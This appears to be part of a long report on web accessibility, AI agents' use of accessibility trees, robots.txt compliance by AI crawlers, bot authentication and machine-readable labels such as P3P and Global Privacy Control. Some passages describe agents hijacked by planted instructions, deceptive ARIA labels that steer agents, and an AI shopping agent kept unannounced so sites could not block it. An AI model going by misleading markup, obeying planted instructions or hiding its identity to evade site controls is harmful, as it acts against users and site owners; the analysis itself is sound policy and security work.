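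Voluntary standards alone did not make the web accessible. The Department of Justice cited disability organisations' evidence that voluntary compliance had not produced equal access, and a federal disability council's finding that market forces had not produced it in telecommunications and information services. About 21 per cent of American adults have a disability that affects their use of the web, so shops have a reason to make their sites accessible. Yet shopping sites had the most accessibility errors of any category.

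The effect of lawsuits is harder to judge. In *Accessibility Legal Update August 2026*, Nakata (2026) argues that three American rulings from that month suggest the result of a web accessibility suit depends on where the plaintiff files it. Website owners therefore have an uncertain incentive to make their sites accessible. A group representing schools also warned the Department of Justice that tight deadlines could lead to rushed, superficial fixes instead of lasting repairs.

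Better default tools may achieve more, because site owners who use them don't have to know anything about accessibility. In WebAIM's survey, home pages made with the site builder Webflow averaged 28.4 errors, compared with 50.0 for WordPress and 97.0 for 1C-Bitrix. Careful designers may prefer certain builders, so the tools may not explain the whole gap.

AI models now write many of these pages, which allows a more direct test. In Microsoft's *A11y LLM Eval Report*, the best model's code passed the accessibility tests 25 per cent of the time without guidance. In the report's comparison of instructions, code written with basic accessibility guidance passed 60 per cent of the time, against about 12 per cent for the control. Without such guidance, AI tools may be making accessibility worse. *From Blind Edits to Verified Repair* (2026) reports that WebAIM named AI-assisted coding as a likely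 contributor to this year's rise in errors. *Can Vibe Coding Produce Accessible Websites* (2026) found text with too little contrast on all 90 websites that coding agents built without special guidance.

Instructions do not fully solve the problem. In some of the same tests, agents given general accessibility guidance added longer ARIA labels that no longer matched the on-screen text, which is also a violation. Still, a handful of companies make the coding agents, and they could improve the defaults for millions of site owners at once. Persuading those companies would be much easier than persuading the owners, though old pages would keep their faults until somebody rebuilt them.

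### Repair without the owner's effort

Other companies have sold overlays as an alternative to changing the site itself. An overlay is a script that the site's owner adds to a page with a line or two of code. It runs in the visitor's browser, where it is meant to find and repair accessibility errors on the page, and it often adds a menu for changing text sizes and colours.

The best-known seller of overlays, accessiBe, claimed that its AI-powered product could make any website comply with the guidelines. In January 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that this claim was false and that the company had presented paid reviews as independent opinions. The FTC's order required accessiBe to pay $1 million and barred it from making such claims without evidence. The case was about advertising, so it did not show that overlays are useless.

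An overlay could detect that the wholesaler's box responds to clicks and label it a button. But if the box contained only a picture of a lorry, the script would have to guess whether pressing it tracked a delivery or placed an order, which the programmer who built the page would know. A wrong guess is worse than none for a blind customer, who has no easy way to check it.

### Agents as readers of the tree

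Agents can read a page's accessibility tree as well as its HTML and screenshots, and Kulikowski and More say that modern agents combine the three. In a post to a W3C mailing list, Grenier observes that several projects for connecting agents to browsers chose the tree as their main input. The tree is attractive partly because it is a shorter description and so uses fewer tokens. A blind participant in the study behind *Morae* (2025) said that "sometimes AI works like a screen reader."

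Repairing a page for disabled people should therefore help agents too, and experiments mostly support this. In *Affora*, Gao (2026) built 60 common page components in plain HTML and in eight popular libraries of ready-made parts. A mid-sized model completed 91 per cent of the tasks with plain HTML and between 68 and 87 per cent with the libraries. In a separate sequence of repairs, correcting roles and names, an ordinary accessibility repair, raised success from 43 to 67 per cent, about half of the total gain. Keeping choices and results visible to the agent, instead of hiding them until it opened a menu, then raised success to 90 per cent.

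Adding extra ARIA labels and structured data did not help agents, which completed 45 of 60 tasks with them and 46 without. Gao was testing his own design system, which made little difference on pages that were already sound. On one test shop, his published rules left success at 8 per cent because they did not cover a hidden selection button. Success rose to 68 per cent once he added a rule for it. A single badly coded control can evidently stop an agent from finishing most of its tasks, as it can stop a blind customer.

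The largest reported difference comes from Elnaffar and Rashidi's *Designing Agent-Ready Websites for AI Web Agents* (2026). They ran three models 300 times on two versions of the same shop. Agents fully completed 49.3 per cent of the tasks on the ordinary version and 89.3 per cent on the one adapted for agents. The adapted shop had clearer labels, but it also had dates, supporting evidence and product data in separate files, so the labels' share of the improvement is unknown. If partly completed tasks count as successes, the rates are closer, at 78 and 91.3 per cent.

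The same pattern appears in desktop software. In *Tactile* (2026), Liu, Zhong and Shi report that OpenAI's agent Codex completed 45.2 per cent of tasks in which the important controls had good accessibility data, and 27.8 per cent of those in which the data was missing or unreliable. The two groups contained different tasks, and the second may have been harder.

Agents resemble screen reader users only up to a point. *Hybrid Computer Use* (2026) explains that the accessibility tree contains only what an application's developers chose to expose, which is why its software also sends the model a screenshot. An agent that finds no "Place order" button in the tree can look for an orange rectangle and click on it, but a blind customer can't. An agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5, tested by Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues, behaved more like a sighted person with a mouse. It completed 78.3 per cent of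 the 60 tasks under normal conditions, but only 41.7 per cent with a keyboard alone and 28.3 per cent with a magnified view of the screen.

Agents will probably need accessible pages less as their vision improves. Gao did not test the strongest models, and Elnaffar and Rashidi used models that were already old. But disabled people's need for them does not shrink in the same way. According to *Position* (2026), more capable general-purpose agents will not solve the problem for blind users, because a confident agent can leave them worse off if they can't detect its mistakes.

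### A right that agents lack

A blind resident who can't renew a licence online has lost access to a public service that her neighbours have, and the law treats this as discrimination. An agent that fails to complete the same form has not suffered an injustice. Gao wants websites to serve both, but says he does not equate agents with disabled users.

The opposing argument is that an agent acts for someone who has rights. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes that agents should inherit the access of the people they represent. This is persuasive when the person is disabled and the agent is her only practical way to use the site. It is weaker for the baker, who could place the flour order herself in two minutes. Saving her time is a good reason for the wholesaler to accommodate her agent, but a weak reason to compel him to.

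This matters for anyone who hopes to rebuild the web to make agents safer. Accessibility has had a civil rights movement, a detailed public standard and binding laws, yet the share of popular home pages with detectable errors has fallen by less than two percentage points in seven years. A campaign for agents would have to rely on site owners' interests. *Agent-Callable Feature Coverage* (2026) appeals to those interests, proposing grades modelled on WCAG's levels and arguing that software built for agents also helps testers and other programs. The wholesaler may well respond if agents bring him orders, but he would be paying to make his site easier to buy from, which would not necessarily make the baker's agent safer.

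### Easier to use, not safer

Accessible web pages make an agent's task easier, whether the task comes from its user or from an attacker who has hijacked it. When an agent is buying flour for a baker, a properly coded button prevents some accidents by making the agent less likely to press the wrong thing, but it also makes an attacker's order easier to place. *Region4Web* (2026), which condenses the accessibility tree so that agents have less to process, acknowledges that this could make large-scale scraping and automated abuse easier. It leaves the remedy to access rules and limits on how often a program may use a site.

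The accessibility tree can also mislead an agent. A button may display "Pay now" while its ARIA label reads "See delivery dates", and an agent that relies on the tree will misjudge what the button does. The guidelines forbid such mismatches, but a dishonest site owner will not follow them. Agents respond strongly to markup, so whoever writes a page's code can use it to guide or mislead them. In an experiment described in *Machine-Readable Ads* (2025), four agents choosing between a coded "Subscribe" button and clickable picture banners chose the button ten times out of ten and never clicked the banners.

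One WCAG requirement is close to a safety rule. At level AA, a page where users make payments, enter legal commitments or delete their data must meet at least one of three conditions: the user can reverse the action, the site checks the entries for mistakes and lets the user correct them, or the user can review and confirm everything before sending it. The requirement is meant to protect people who are more likely to press the wrong key. The undo period that Railway extended to its API after the PocketOS deletion is an example of the first condition. But the site owner may choose which condition to meet, and the easiest to build is usually a confirmation page, where a hijacked agent would click "Confirm".

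## Robots.txt and the control of crawlers

The accessibility campaign asked site owners to change their pages for their visitors. Since 1994, site owners have in turn asked visiting software to keep away from some of those pages, using a plain text file called robots.txt. The file takes almost no effort to write, but it works only if the software cooperates.

### A short text file

A crawler is a program that works its way through the web by following links and fetching the pages they lead to. Search engines use crawlers to build their indexes. In 1994 the webmaster Martijn Koster, whose own site crawlers were overwhelming, proposed that each site keep a file of rules for them to read first. The baker's file might look like this:

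```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /orders/

User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
```

A crawler looks for its rules under its user-agent, the name it gives when it requests a page. The asterisk stands for any crawler without rules of its own, and in the first pair of lines the baker asks those crawlers to stay out of the order pages. In the second pair, the baker asks GPTBot, which collects training text for OpenAI, to stay out of the whole site. If the baker had no such file, crawlers would treat the whole site as open to them.

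The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, adopted the protocol as a proposed standard in 2022. *RFC 9309* describes the rules as ones that crawlers "are requested to honor" and as "not a form of access authorization". The baker's server will send her order pages to any program that requests them, so she needs a password to keep them private. Anyone can also read robots.txt, so listing a private page there reveals its address.

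### The old bargain

Search companies had good reasons to obey robots.txt. The pages that owners excluded were often useless in an index, and owners could block a crawler that kept crashing their servers. Owners who let crawlers in got readers in return. Lee and Becker describe this exchange in *Your site, your rules* as a deal that held for 30 years. They work for Cloudflare, which handles traffic for more than a fifth of web domains and sells tools for blocking bots, so the company gains when owners decide that the deal is over.

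AI training weakened the deal because a developer that has copied a page for training doesn't need to send anyone back to it. Site owners quickly responded by restricting AI crawlers. *Consent in Crisis*, a 2024 study by Longpre and colleagues cited in *terms.txt* (2026), examined the sites behind several large collections of training text. In April 2023, hardly any of that text was off limits to AI crawlers. A year later, robots.txt rules barred them from more than 5 per cent of it, and from more than a quarter of the text from the most actively maintained sites.

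Then chatbots began to fetch pages live. When someone asks a chatbot for a rye bread recipe, it may load a baker's page, extract the recipe and present it in the chat, so the reader never sees her site or the advertisement for her Saturday classes. An agent may also click links and fill in forms. Fortune (2026) reports an estimate by the security company HUMAN that traffic from agents taking such actions grew by 7,851 per cent in a year. Growth that large usually means the starting point was tiny, and training crawlers still made up 67.5 per cent of AI traffic. But their share is falling, so rules written for them apply to a shrinking proportion of AI traffic.

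### Which bots obey which rules

The best controlled test comes from Duke University. Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, used four versions of the file on a busy university site for two weeks each. The first let bots go almost everywhere. The second asked them to wait 30 seconds between pages, a common request that isn't part of the official standard. The third asked most bots to visit only one directory, and the fourth asked most to stay out completely.

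Average compliance was 62 per cent with the 30-second delay, 31 per cent with the single directory and 26 per cent with the full ban. Kim and colleagues conclude that bots are less likely to obey stricter rules. However, the 62 per cent figure overstates the bots' obedience, because many were already waiting 30 seconds between pages before the rule was introduced.

Compliance varied greatly between bots. Under the full ban, a bot scored 100 per cent if it requested only robots.txt, which it was always allowed to read.

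| Bot | Operator and purpose | Had the operator promised to obey? | Kept to the single directory | Obeyed the full ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClaudeBot | Anthropic, training | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Amazonbot | Amazon, AI search | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| GPTBot | OpenAI, training | Yes | 31% | 100% |
| ChatGPT-User | OpenAI, live fetching | Yes | 13% | 100% |
| PerplexityBot | Perplexity, AI search | No | 90% | 20% |
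| Applebot | Apple, AI search | Yes | 44% | 4% |
| Bytespider | ByteDance, training | No | 0% | 3% |
| HeadlessChrome | Anyone, a browser with no window | Unknown | 28% | 1% |

Contrary to the general trend, OpenAI's two bots ignored the partial ban but obeyed the total one. The partial ban came first, so they may have been slow to register the rules. In a separate check on other sites, Kim and colleagues found that fewer than 40 per cent of AI assistants and AI search crawlers rechecked robots.txt within a week. During the total ban, 15 of the 47 bots they examined never checked the file.

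The results also depend on bots giving their real names. Any program can call itself GPTBot, and Kim and colleagues suspect that impostors explain some of the violations by bots that otherwise complied. Known bots made only 42 per cent of the visits in their wider data. The rest came from people and from programs with no recognisable name, in unknown proportions. The university also exempted eight bots from the two bans, including Google's and Bing's main crawlers, so the experiment can't show how the largest search engines would have responded.

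In a smaller, earlier study that Kim and colleagues describe, all six AI bots whose operators had promised to respect robots.txt did so. The operator of the seventh, Bytespider, had made no such promise, and the bot ignored the file. A promise is therefore some evidence that a bot will comply, but Applebot's score is a reason for site owners not to rely on one.

### When a user sends the bot

PPC Land (2026) reports that in December 2025 OpenAI removed the commitment to obey robots.txt from its description of ChatGPT-User, the bot that loads a page when a user's question calls for it. OpenAI now states that the rules may not apply because a user started the request. Perplexity takes the same view of its live fetcher, and Google states that fetchers of this kind generally ignore the file. Anthropic says that all three of its bots obey robots.txt, including the one that fetches pages for users.

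A program that loads one page for one person can arguably ignore robots.txt, because it does much the same job as a browser, which doesn't consult the file when a person clicks a link. The baker could reply that a person with a browser would have seen the advertisement for her classes. Both points are correct, and the IETF's definition doesn't settle whether such a program is a crawler, since it describes crawlers only as "automated clients" and gives search engines as its example.

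The newest figures on how often AI bots ignore robots.txt come mostly from TollBit, a company that sells content licences and helps publishers charge bots. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* reports that AI bots bypassed robots.txt in 13.26 per cent of their requests in the second quarter of 2025, about four times an earlier level. Digiday gives TollBit's figure for the fourth quarter as 30 per cent overall and 42 per cent for ChatGPT.

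TollBit has an interest in showing that robots.txt doesn't work, and its measure can rise without any bot behaving worse. If a site owner adds a rule against a bot that never reads the file, TollBit counts the bot's usual visits as new violations when they break that rule. It also counts every request to a forbidden page, whether or not the operator agreed to obey the file. PPC Land reports TollBit's finding that in the first half of 2026, about 15 per cent of identified AI page fetchers reached forbidden pages on European sites. This doesn't show an improvement on the 30 per cent figure, because it counts fetchers instead of requests and covers only Europe.

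ChatGPT-User reached forbidden pages on nearly half of the European sites that had named it in their robots.txt files. Newer fetchers look better partly because few site owners have heard of them, so few sites have rules for them to break. Only 9 per cent of European sites disallow Anthropic's live fetcher, compared with 26 per cent in North America. Agents that drive an ordinary browser may not appear in these counts, since their visits can look like a person's.

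An agent's builder could make robots.txt binding by having the agent software check the file before each request and refuse forbidden addresses. Even a hijacked model could not open them. The baker's flour wholesaler could then keep agents out of his checkout with one line in the file, but that line would also stop the baker's agent from buying flour. And an attacker who plants instructions on his own website is unlikely to use robots.txt to keep agents away.

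### From requests to barriers

Site owners who want to do more than ask bots to stay away have to detect and block them. Kim and colleagues explain that the older methods all have known weaknesses. A site can block the network addresses a bot uses, but the operator can switch to new ones. It can show visitors a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for machines, but AI models now solve these easily and people still find them a nuisance. Some owners have resorted to tarpits, which feed a scraper endless fake pages.

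Cloudflare can block a bot before its request reaches the site. In July 2026 it divided AI traffic into three groups: search, training, and agents acting for someone in real time. According to Cloudflare's *New options to manage AI traffic* (2026), all customers, including free ones, can now allow or block each group separately. PPC Land reports that the default for sites joining Cloudflare after 15 September is to block training crawlers and agents on pages with advertisements but allow search crawlers.

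Cloudflare has also attached a penalty to an advisory signal. Its customers can add a line to robots.txt stating whether a visitor may store nothing, quote and link back, or reproduce the page in full. A bot that Cloudflare catches abusing these signals loses its verified status, and Cloudflare blocks unverified bots by default. Lee and Becker call this "a deterrent with teeth". Its strength depends on Cloudflare's size, since the same threat from a small hosting company would deter few bot operators.

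Blocking works best when sites can verify a bot's identity, and Web Bot Auth is designed to let them do that. A bot's operator creates two linked keys, publishes one and keeps the other secret. The bot signs each request with the secret key, and the site checks the signature against the published key. An impostor that copies the name GPTBot still can't produce OpenAI's signature. In *Building an open Agentic Internet*, Galilee, Papper and Galloni present Web Bot Auth as an open standard that anyone can implement, and Cloudflare builds its own services on it. Web Bot Auth's designers took it to the IETF in 2025, but sites can check signatures without waiting for a final standard. Payment companies also have uses for signed identity.

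A signature shows who runs an agent, but not whether the agent is doing what its user wants. If a planted instruction caused the baker's agent to order 400 sacks of flour, the order would still carry a valid signature. The wholesaler would at least know which company to complain to, but he would need another check to stop the order.

Signing every request also makes it easier to track an agent across the web. Galilee and colleagues describe a partial solution, Private Access Control Tokens, which Cloudflare announced with Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Shopify. A site that already knows a customer, perhaps from past purchases, gives her agent a token to show to other sites. The token lets the first site vouch for her without naming her.

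Paid crawling is less settled. In July 2025 Cloudflare opened a marketplace in which owners could charge AI companies for each page their bots fetched. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *Cloudflare tightens AI crawler controls for publishers* that a year later Cloudflare was moving to a system in which the AI company pays when it uses the content in an answer. Its named partners are You.com and Ceramic.ai, neither of which is among the largest AI companies. Charging by use should suit an owner whose recipe is crawled once but appears in thousands of answers. But the owner, who can count fetches directly, has to trust somebody else's count of uses, because only the AI company sees every answer.

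### A better-worded request

Meanwhile, the IETF has been trying to improve the request itself. With robots.txt, the baker can only tell bots which pages they may fetch. To let search engines list her recipes while keeping them out of training data, she has to know which bots do which job and name each one. If the same bot does both, she can't separate the two uses.

In January 2025 the IETF set up a working group called AI Preferences to define a common vocabulary for publishers' preferences about AI crawlers. The group expected to deliver it by September. The following month, the IETF's update *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025) reported that the group's last call for objections had not gone as expected. IETF notes from a later meeting in Zurich describe the group as "back to square one", with members disputing terms as basic as "search" and "AI output".

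By March 2026, the chairs of the IETF's AIPREF group were removing disputed terms to get a minimal version finished. IETF's *AIPREF April 2026 Meeting Minutes* (2026) show that the group was defining its categories by what a company does with content instead of how it collects it. The group had planned to submit the finished text in August. On 19 August, Thomson (2026) published another draft of *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences*. The companion draft, on attaching a preference to a page, had expired by July, according to the document list in IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)*.

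Crawler operators could still ignore a finished vocabulary, because the group's charter excludes both technical enforcement and ways of authenticating crawlers. The vocabulary would help by making owners' wishes clear enough for a company to follow or a court to enforce.

### Robots.txt in court

American website owners have had little success persuading courts to treat robots.txt as a barrier. Ziff Davis, which publishes CNET, Mashable and IGN, sued OpenAI under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids circumventing a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. Judge Sidney Stein dismissed that claim on 15 December 2025. He compared the file to a sign asking visitors to keep off the grass, according to MLex's *US judge rules for OpenAI, says robots.txt files don't control access* (2025).

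Ziff Davis tried again, alleging that reputable bots obey the file by default and that OpenAI had reconfigured GPTBot to bypass it after employees found that compliance hindered their work. Three days after the first ruling, Stein (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*, held that the claim would fail even if the allegations were true. Under the act, a measure controls access if visitors need some information or process, applied with the owner's authority, to get in. A password meets this test, but robots.txt keeps a bot out only if its maker has chosen to make it read and obey the file.

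Stein decided only that ignoring robots.txt is different from circumventing a technical barrier to access. His rulings do not make it lawful to copy whatever the file forbids, and he let other claims against OpenAI go ahead, including one for contributory copyright infringement.

European law gives robots.txt requests more weight. The EU's 2019 copyright directive lets companies copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining, unless the owner has reserved that right in an appropriate way, such as by machine-readable means for online content. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for identifying and respecting these reservations. Companies that sign the copyright chapter of a voluntary 2025 code of practice also commit to following robots.txt when they crawl. A robots.txt file can therefore help make copying unlawful in Europe, even though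 it doesn't technically block crawlers. But these rules cover copying for mining and training, so they offer much less to a shop that wants to keep agents out of its checkout.

### Amazon and the unnamed agent

In 2025 the AI company Perplexity released Comet, a web browser with an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop for its user. The Assistant sends screenshots of the page in the user's browser to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive before the launch that it would not allow this. The dispute centers on Perplexity's decision not to have Comet announce when the Assistant was active. With that announcement, Amazon could have blocked it.

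Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. It won a preliminary injunction in March 2026, but the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw it out on 4 August. The federal law punishes anyone who intentionally "accesses" a computer without authorisation. Judge Milan Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, reasoned that the Assistant is a tool and that only the user's browser communicates with Amazon, so the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers. He added that Amazon's interpretation could expose shoppers to criminal liability for helping Perplexity.

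Amazon also argued that the Assistant created security risks. Smith found the evidence limited. Only one of the risks in the declaration by Amazon's expert involved a shopping site, and that site wasn't Amazon. Perplexity also said it had fixed any such problems. Smith was judging only the evidence in this case, and the attack success rates that developers publish for browser agents show that the general worry is reasonable.

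Smith decided only that Amazon was unlikely to prove "access" on the facts before him. He left open whether Perplexity might control the Assistant enough to change that conclusion, as well as claims outside the hacking laws and Amazon's right to set terms of service for its users. An agent that runs on its developer's own servers and contacts Amazon directly would raise a different question. The ruling is therefore narrower than the claim in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) that retailers now face agent traffic that no statute lets them bar.

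MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit left its decision in place in September. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that on 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted. Amazon had begun blocking Muse, Meta's new agent, the evening before. It made a contractual argument, telling users that an unauthorised agent breached the conditions they had agreed to.

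Amazon complains that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to capture customers' login details. Meta says Muse can't see passwords. According to Constantin, Amazon also complains that agents bypass its personalised recommendations. Amazon sells its own agent products, so its commercial reasons for keeping rivals out are hard to separate from its safety reasons.

The case shows why honest labelling is hard to sustain. Amazon blocks Comet's agent when it is identified, but the agent may get through when it isn't. Developers will willingly identify their agents only if sites treat identified agents better than anonymous ones. Otherwise, agents will tend to work through the user's logged-in browser, where scoped tokens can't limit their access.

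### Who gets shut out

A robots.txt rule puts the burden on the crawler's operator. A site owner can write the rule in two lines, but the operator of every crawler has to find it, interpret it and keep checking for changes. Careless operators don't do this, so the system works only as long as most of the traffic comes from companies with reputations to protect.

Enforcement shifts the work to the site, which must identify its visitors and decide which to admit. Amazon's employees spent many hours building tools to detect and block Comet. The baker can have Cloudflare do this for free, but she then depends on its categories, which may not match her wishes. *terms.txt* reports that more than a third of classified crawler requests come from bots that serve several purposes. According to PPC Land, Cloudflare's September policy applies the stricter of the owner's two choices to a crawler that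 combines search and training. Googlebot is one of the examples given, so a baker who blocks training could disappear from Google's search results unless she opts out.

Blocking AI crawlers can reduce a publisher's traffic even when it works as intended. PPC Land describes research from Rutgers and the Wharton School in which news publishers that blocked the crawlers through robots.txt lost about 7 per cent of their weekly traffic within six weeks. The drop appeared in data on people's browsing, so the publishers had lost human readers as well as bots.

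Longpre and colleagues warned that publishers trying to stop commercial training also block research and archive crawlers, because robots.txt has no reliable way to tell them apart. Scrapers that ignore the file still get the pages that compliant archives have to skip.

Barriers stop more of the scrapers, but they can also make access harder for small, honest crawlers. OpenAI can negotiate with Cloudflare and has staff to manage its signing keys. A graduate student collecting pages for a study of bread prices may have neither a verified bot nor a budget for paid access. Web Bot Auth would let the student prove who she is, but each site, or Cloudflare on its behalf, would still have to decide whether to admit a crawler it didn't know.

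## Machine-readable labels on websites, from P3P to llms.txt

Site owners can also go beyond asking crawlers to keep out and publish machine-readable labels, which describe a page or a business practice in a form a program can process without interpreting prose. The baker's agent could use a reliable label to find out what a flour wholesaler charges, or whether he will sell the baker's phone number. How far she can rely on the label depends on who writes it, who reads it, whether anyone checks it and what the writer gains.

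### Two views from 2001

The most ambitious plan for labels appeared in *The Semantic Web* (Berners-Lee, Hendler and Lassila, 2001), whose first author, Tim Berners-Lee, invented the web. In its example, a woman called Lucy asks her agent to arrange regular physical therapy for her mother. The agent retrieves the prescribed treatment and looks for a suitable provider. It doesn't have to be very clever, because doctors, clinics and insurers have labelled their data in terms that programs share. These labels form an envelope in Floridi's sense, made of data instead of physical structures.

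In the same year, the writer Cory Doctorow attacked such hopes in *Metacrap* (2001). He took the example of washing machine suppliers who agree on common terms for capacity, price, and energy and water use, then publish details of their stock in those terms. He raised seven objections. Four concern the people who fill in the labels: they lie, they are lazy, they make stupid mistakes and they are poor judges of themselves. The other three concern the vocabulary. No scheme of categories is neutral, the choice of what to measure affects which products look good, and there is always more than one way to describe a thing.

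Lying is the most serious of these for safety, because writers lie where the truth would hurt them, while careless errors can occur anywhere. Doctorow put more trust in evidence that people leave without trying to describe themselves, such as the links between pages that Google counts.

### Schema.org and its readers

In 2011 Google, Microsoft and Yahoo launched schema.org, a shared vocabulary for labelling the contents of web pages. The baker can add code to her rye bread recipe that marks "40 minutes" as the baking time and a photograph as the finished loaf. Visitors don't see the code, but Google can use it to show the time and photograph next to her link in its search results, a display it calls a rich result.

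Lucy's clinics would have had to label their data without knowing whether agents would ever read it. Large search engines read Schema.org markup from the start, and it spread because they rewarded site owners for using it. Google still recommends the markup for rich results, although it says its generative AI search doesn't require it.

Search engines can also check much of this markup against the page it describes. If the baker's code gives a baking time of 10 minutes and her recipe gives 40, a program can find the mismatch and Google can withdraw the rich result, but an invented customer rating is harder to catch.

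### Short codes for cookies

A web page doesn't show what its owner does with visitors' data. The Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P), which the W3C adopted in 2002, was an attempt to make sites declare it. A site could publish a full privacy policy in a structured format, along with a compact policy, a row of short codes that its server sent with each cookie. (A cookie is data that a site stores in a visitor's browser, often to recognise her later.) The code `NOI` meant that the site kept no information identifying the visitor, `TEL` that it might phone her to sell things, and `IND` that it might keep her data indefinitely.

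Microsoft's Internet Explorer 6 to 8 used these codes to decide which cookies to accept. It was strictest with third-party cookies, which come from companies other than the site the user is visiting, usually advertisers. Under the default settings, which most people never changed, an advertiser that tracked identifiable people without offering them a choice had these options.

| What the advertiser sent with its cookie | What Internet Explorer did |
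|---|---|
| No compact policy | Rejected the cookie |
| An honest policy | Rejected the cookie |
| A false policy, claiming that it kept no identifying data | Accepted the cookie |
| A meaningless code | Accepted the cookie |

The last row was possible because the browser checked only for combinations of codes classed as unacceptable. It ignored codes it didn't recognise and didn't check that the required ones were there, so a nonsense policy passed. Amazon's policy consisted of the invented code `AMZN`, and Facebook's in 2009 was `HONK`.

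Leon, Cranor and colleagues (2010), in *Token Attempt*, collected compact policies from 33,139 sites and used a program to check them for invalid, missing or conflicting codes. They found errors at 11,176 sites, or 34 per cent. Internet Explorer would have accepted about 98 per cent of the faulty policies.

Some of these errors were innocent, such as when administrators swapped letters, writing `OPT` for `OTP`, or used codes from an early draft of the standard. A few companies that hosted many sites also repeated the same mistake across all of them, and when Leon and colleagues counted each domain once, the error rate fell to 24 per cent. The sites also don't represent the whole web. Hils, Woods and Böhme (2021), in *Privacy Preference Signals*, point out that most of them came from a search engine designed to find sites that respected privacy, so one might have expected better results than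 average.

But a program can detect only malformed policies, so 34 per cent is a minimum. A blog post from the publisher O'Reilly had offered a row of codes that would get a cookie past any privacy setting, and 4,360 of the sites used exactly that row, which contained no errors the program could find. Leon and colleagues checked 30 of these sites by hand and could find no ordinary privacy policy at 15. At the other 15, the policy did not match the codes.

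Microsoft undermined its own filter too. Its support site recommended the invalid policy `CAO PSA OUR` to developers whose cookies the browser was blocking by mistake, and 2,756 sites used it. Someone on a question-and-answer site posted a sample policy with a warning that the codes must be true of the site using them, but Leon and colleagues found no copies of that policy.

### Why a false label paid

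An advertiser gains by lying about a cookie when the cookie earns more than the penalty for lying multiplied by the chance of being penalized. Internet Explorer made the gain from lying large by blocking the cookies of advertisers who told the truth. Regulators from several countries had agreed in 2002 that P3P policies were legally binding, but by 2010 the US Federal Trade Commission had brought no cases over false ones, so the chance of a penalty was close to zero.

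Honest but unfavourable labels were therefore very rare. Of the 21,963 policies without detectable errors, only 118 would have failed Internet Explorer's check. Many companies with worse practices presumably published no policy, since an honest one would have got their cookies blocked anyway.

Certification by TRUSTe, a company that awarded privacy seals to websites, did not reduce errors. Of the 391 certified sites with compact policies, 134 (34 per cent) had errors in those policies, the same rate as in the whole sample. This suggests that TRUSTe didn't look at the codes.

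The designers knew about the weakness early. In January 2002, before the W3C had finished the standard, Lorrie Cranor, who later co-wrote the study, criticised a proposal to add a code that Internet Explorer would ignore. She wrote that the code basically meant "just kidding", and that the site would still be making a statement about its practices (Cranor, 2002). The rule was clear, but nobody enforced it. Leon and colleagues thought that a browser that rejected malformed policies would have reduced the errors, though some sites might then have lied in ways that were harder to detect. Microsoft dropped P3P in 2016.

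### One signal without a law and one with

After P3P, privacy advocates tried a label that the visitor sends and the site reads. Do Not Track, which a W3C group began to standardise in 2011, added the line `DNT: 1` to every request from the browser. All the major browsers adopted it. By 2011, 17 per cent of American Firefox users had turned it on, according to Firefox's maker, Mozilla.

A site could lose advertising income by obeying the signal and lost nothing by ignoring it. Hils and colleagues cite a count of only nine companies that publicly committed to supporting the signal. The Interactive Advertising Bureau (IAB), the advertising industry's standards body, left the W3C group after Microsoft announced that its browser would send the signal by default. The group closed in 2019 without finishing its work.

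Global Privacy Control, first published as a draft in 2020, is technically almost the same. The browser adds `Sec-GPC: 1` to each request. But California's privacy law, the CCPA, gives residents the right to stop a business from selling or sharing their data, and the state's regulations require businesses to treat the signal as a request to stop. The law covers companies that have at least $25 million in yearly revenue or deal in personal data on a large scale, so it would probably not apply to the flour wholesaler.

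Because the two signals are so alike, comparing them gives a rough idea of what the law added. Many sites record each visitor's choice in a short code called a consent string, which advertisers are supposed to read, so researchers can observe part of the response from outside. In *Websites' Global Privacy Control Compliance at Scale and over Time*, Hausladen, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined sites that showed signs of selling or sharing data and kept at least one such record. In December 2023, 44 per cent of these sites correctly registered the opt-out in every record they kept, and four months later 45 per cent did.

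In *One String to Rule Them All*, Aziz and Wilson (2026) visited 7,896 popular sites from Californian network addresses in late 2025. About 47 per cent of the sites with consent strings registered the opt-out. That is a far higher rate than Do Not Track achieved, but more than half of these sites still failed to register a legally binding request. The rate may not hold for other sites, because those with consent strings have already made some effort to comply.

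Sites often fail to send even a correct string to advertisers. Aziz and Wilson found that sites never sent one to 82.7 per cent of the advertisers in their data. When Aziz and Wilson turned on Global Privacy Control or opted out by other means, between 57 and 64 per cent of sites loaded fewer tracking pixels, the invisible images that report a visit to an advertiser. Only 5 to 7 per cent stopped loading them entirely. Some of the decline may be chance, because advertising varies from visit to visit and the researchers made only one crawl without an opt-out for comparison. Some of the remaining tracking may be legal, since the law lets a site share data with contractors that use it only on the site's behalf.

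### Fines in California

Pixel Envy's *WebXRay Audit Finds Opt-Out Tracking Requests Are Not Honoured* quotes a report that California's attorney general fined the cosmetics chain Sephora $1.2 million in 2022 for ignoring Global Privacy Control, and that Disney later paid $2.75 million under the same law. webXray's audit found that most popular sites still tracked users who had opted out. The company sells its software to lawyers looking for violations, so it gains from finding them, but Aziz and Wilson's results support the same conclusion.

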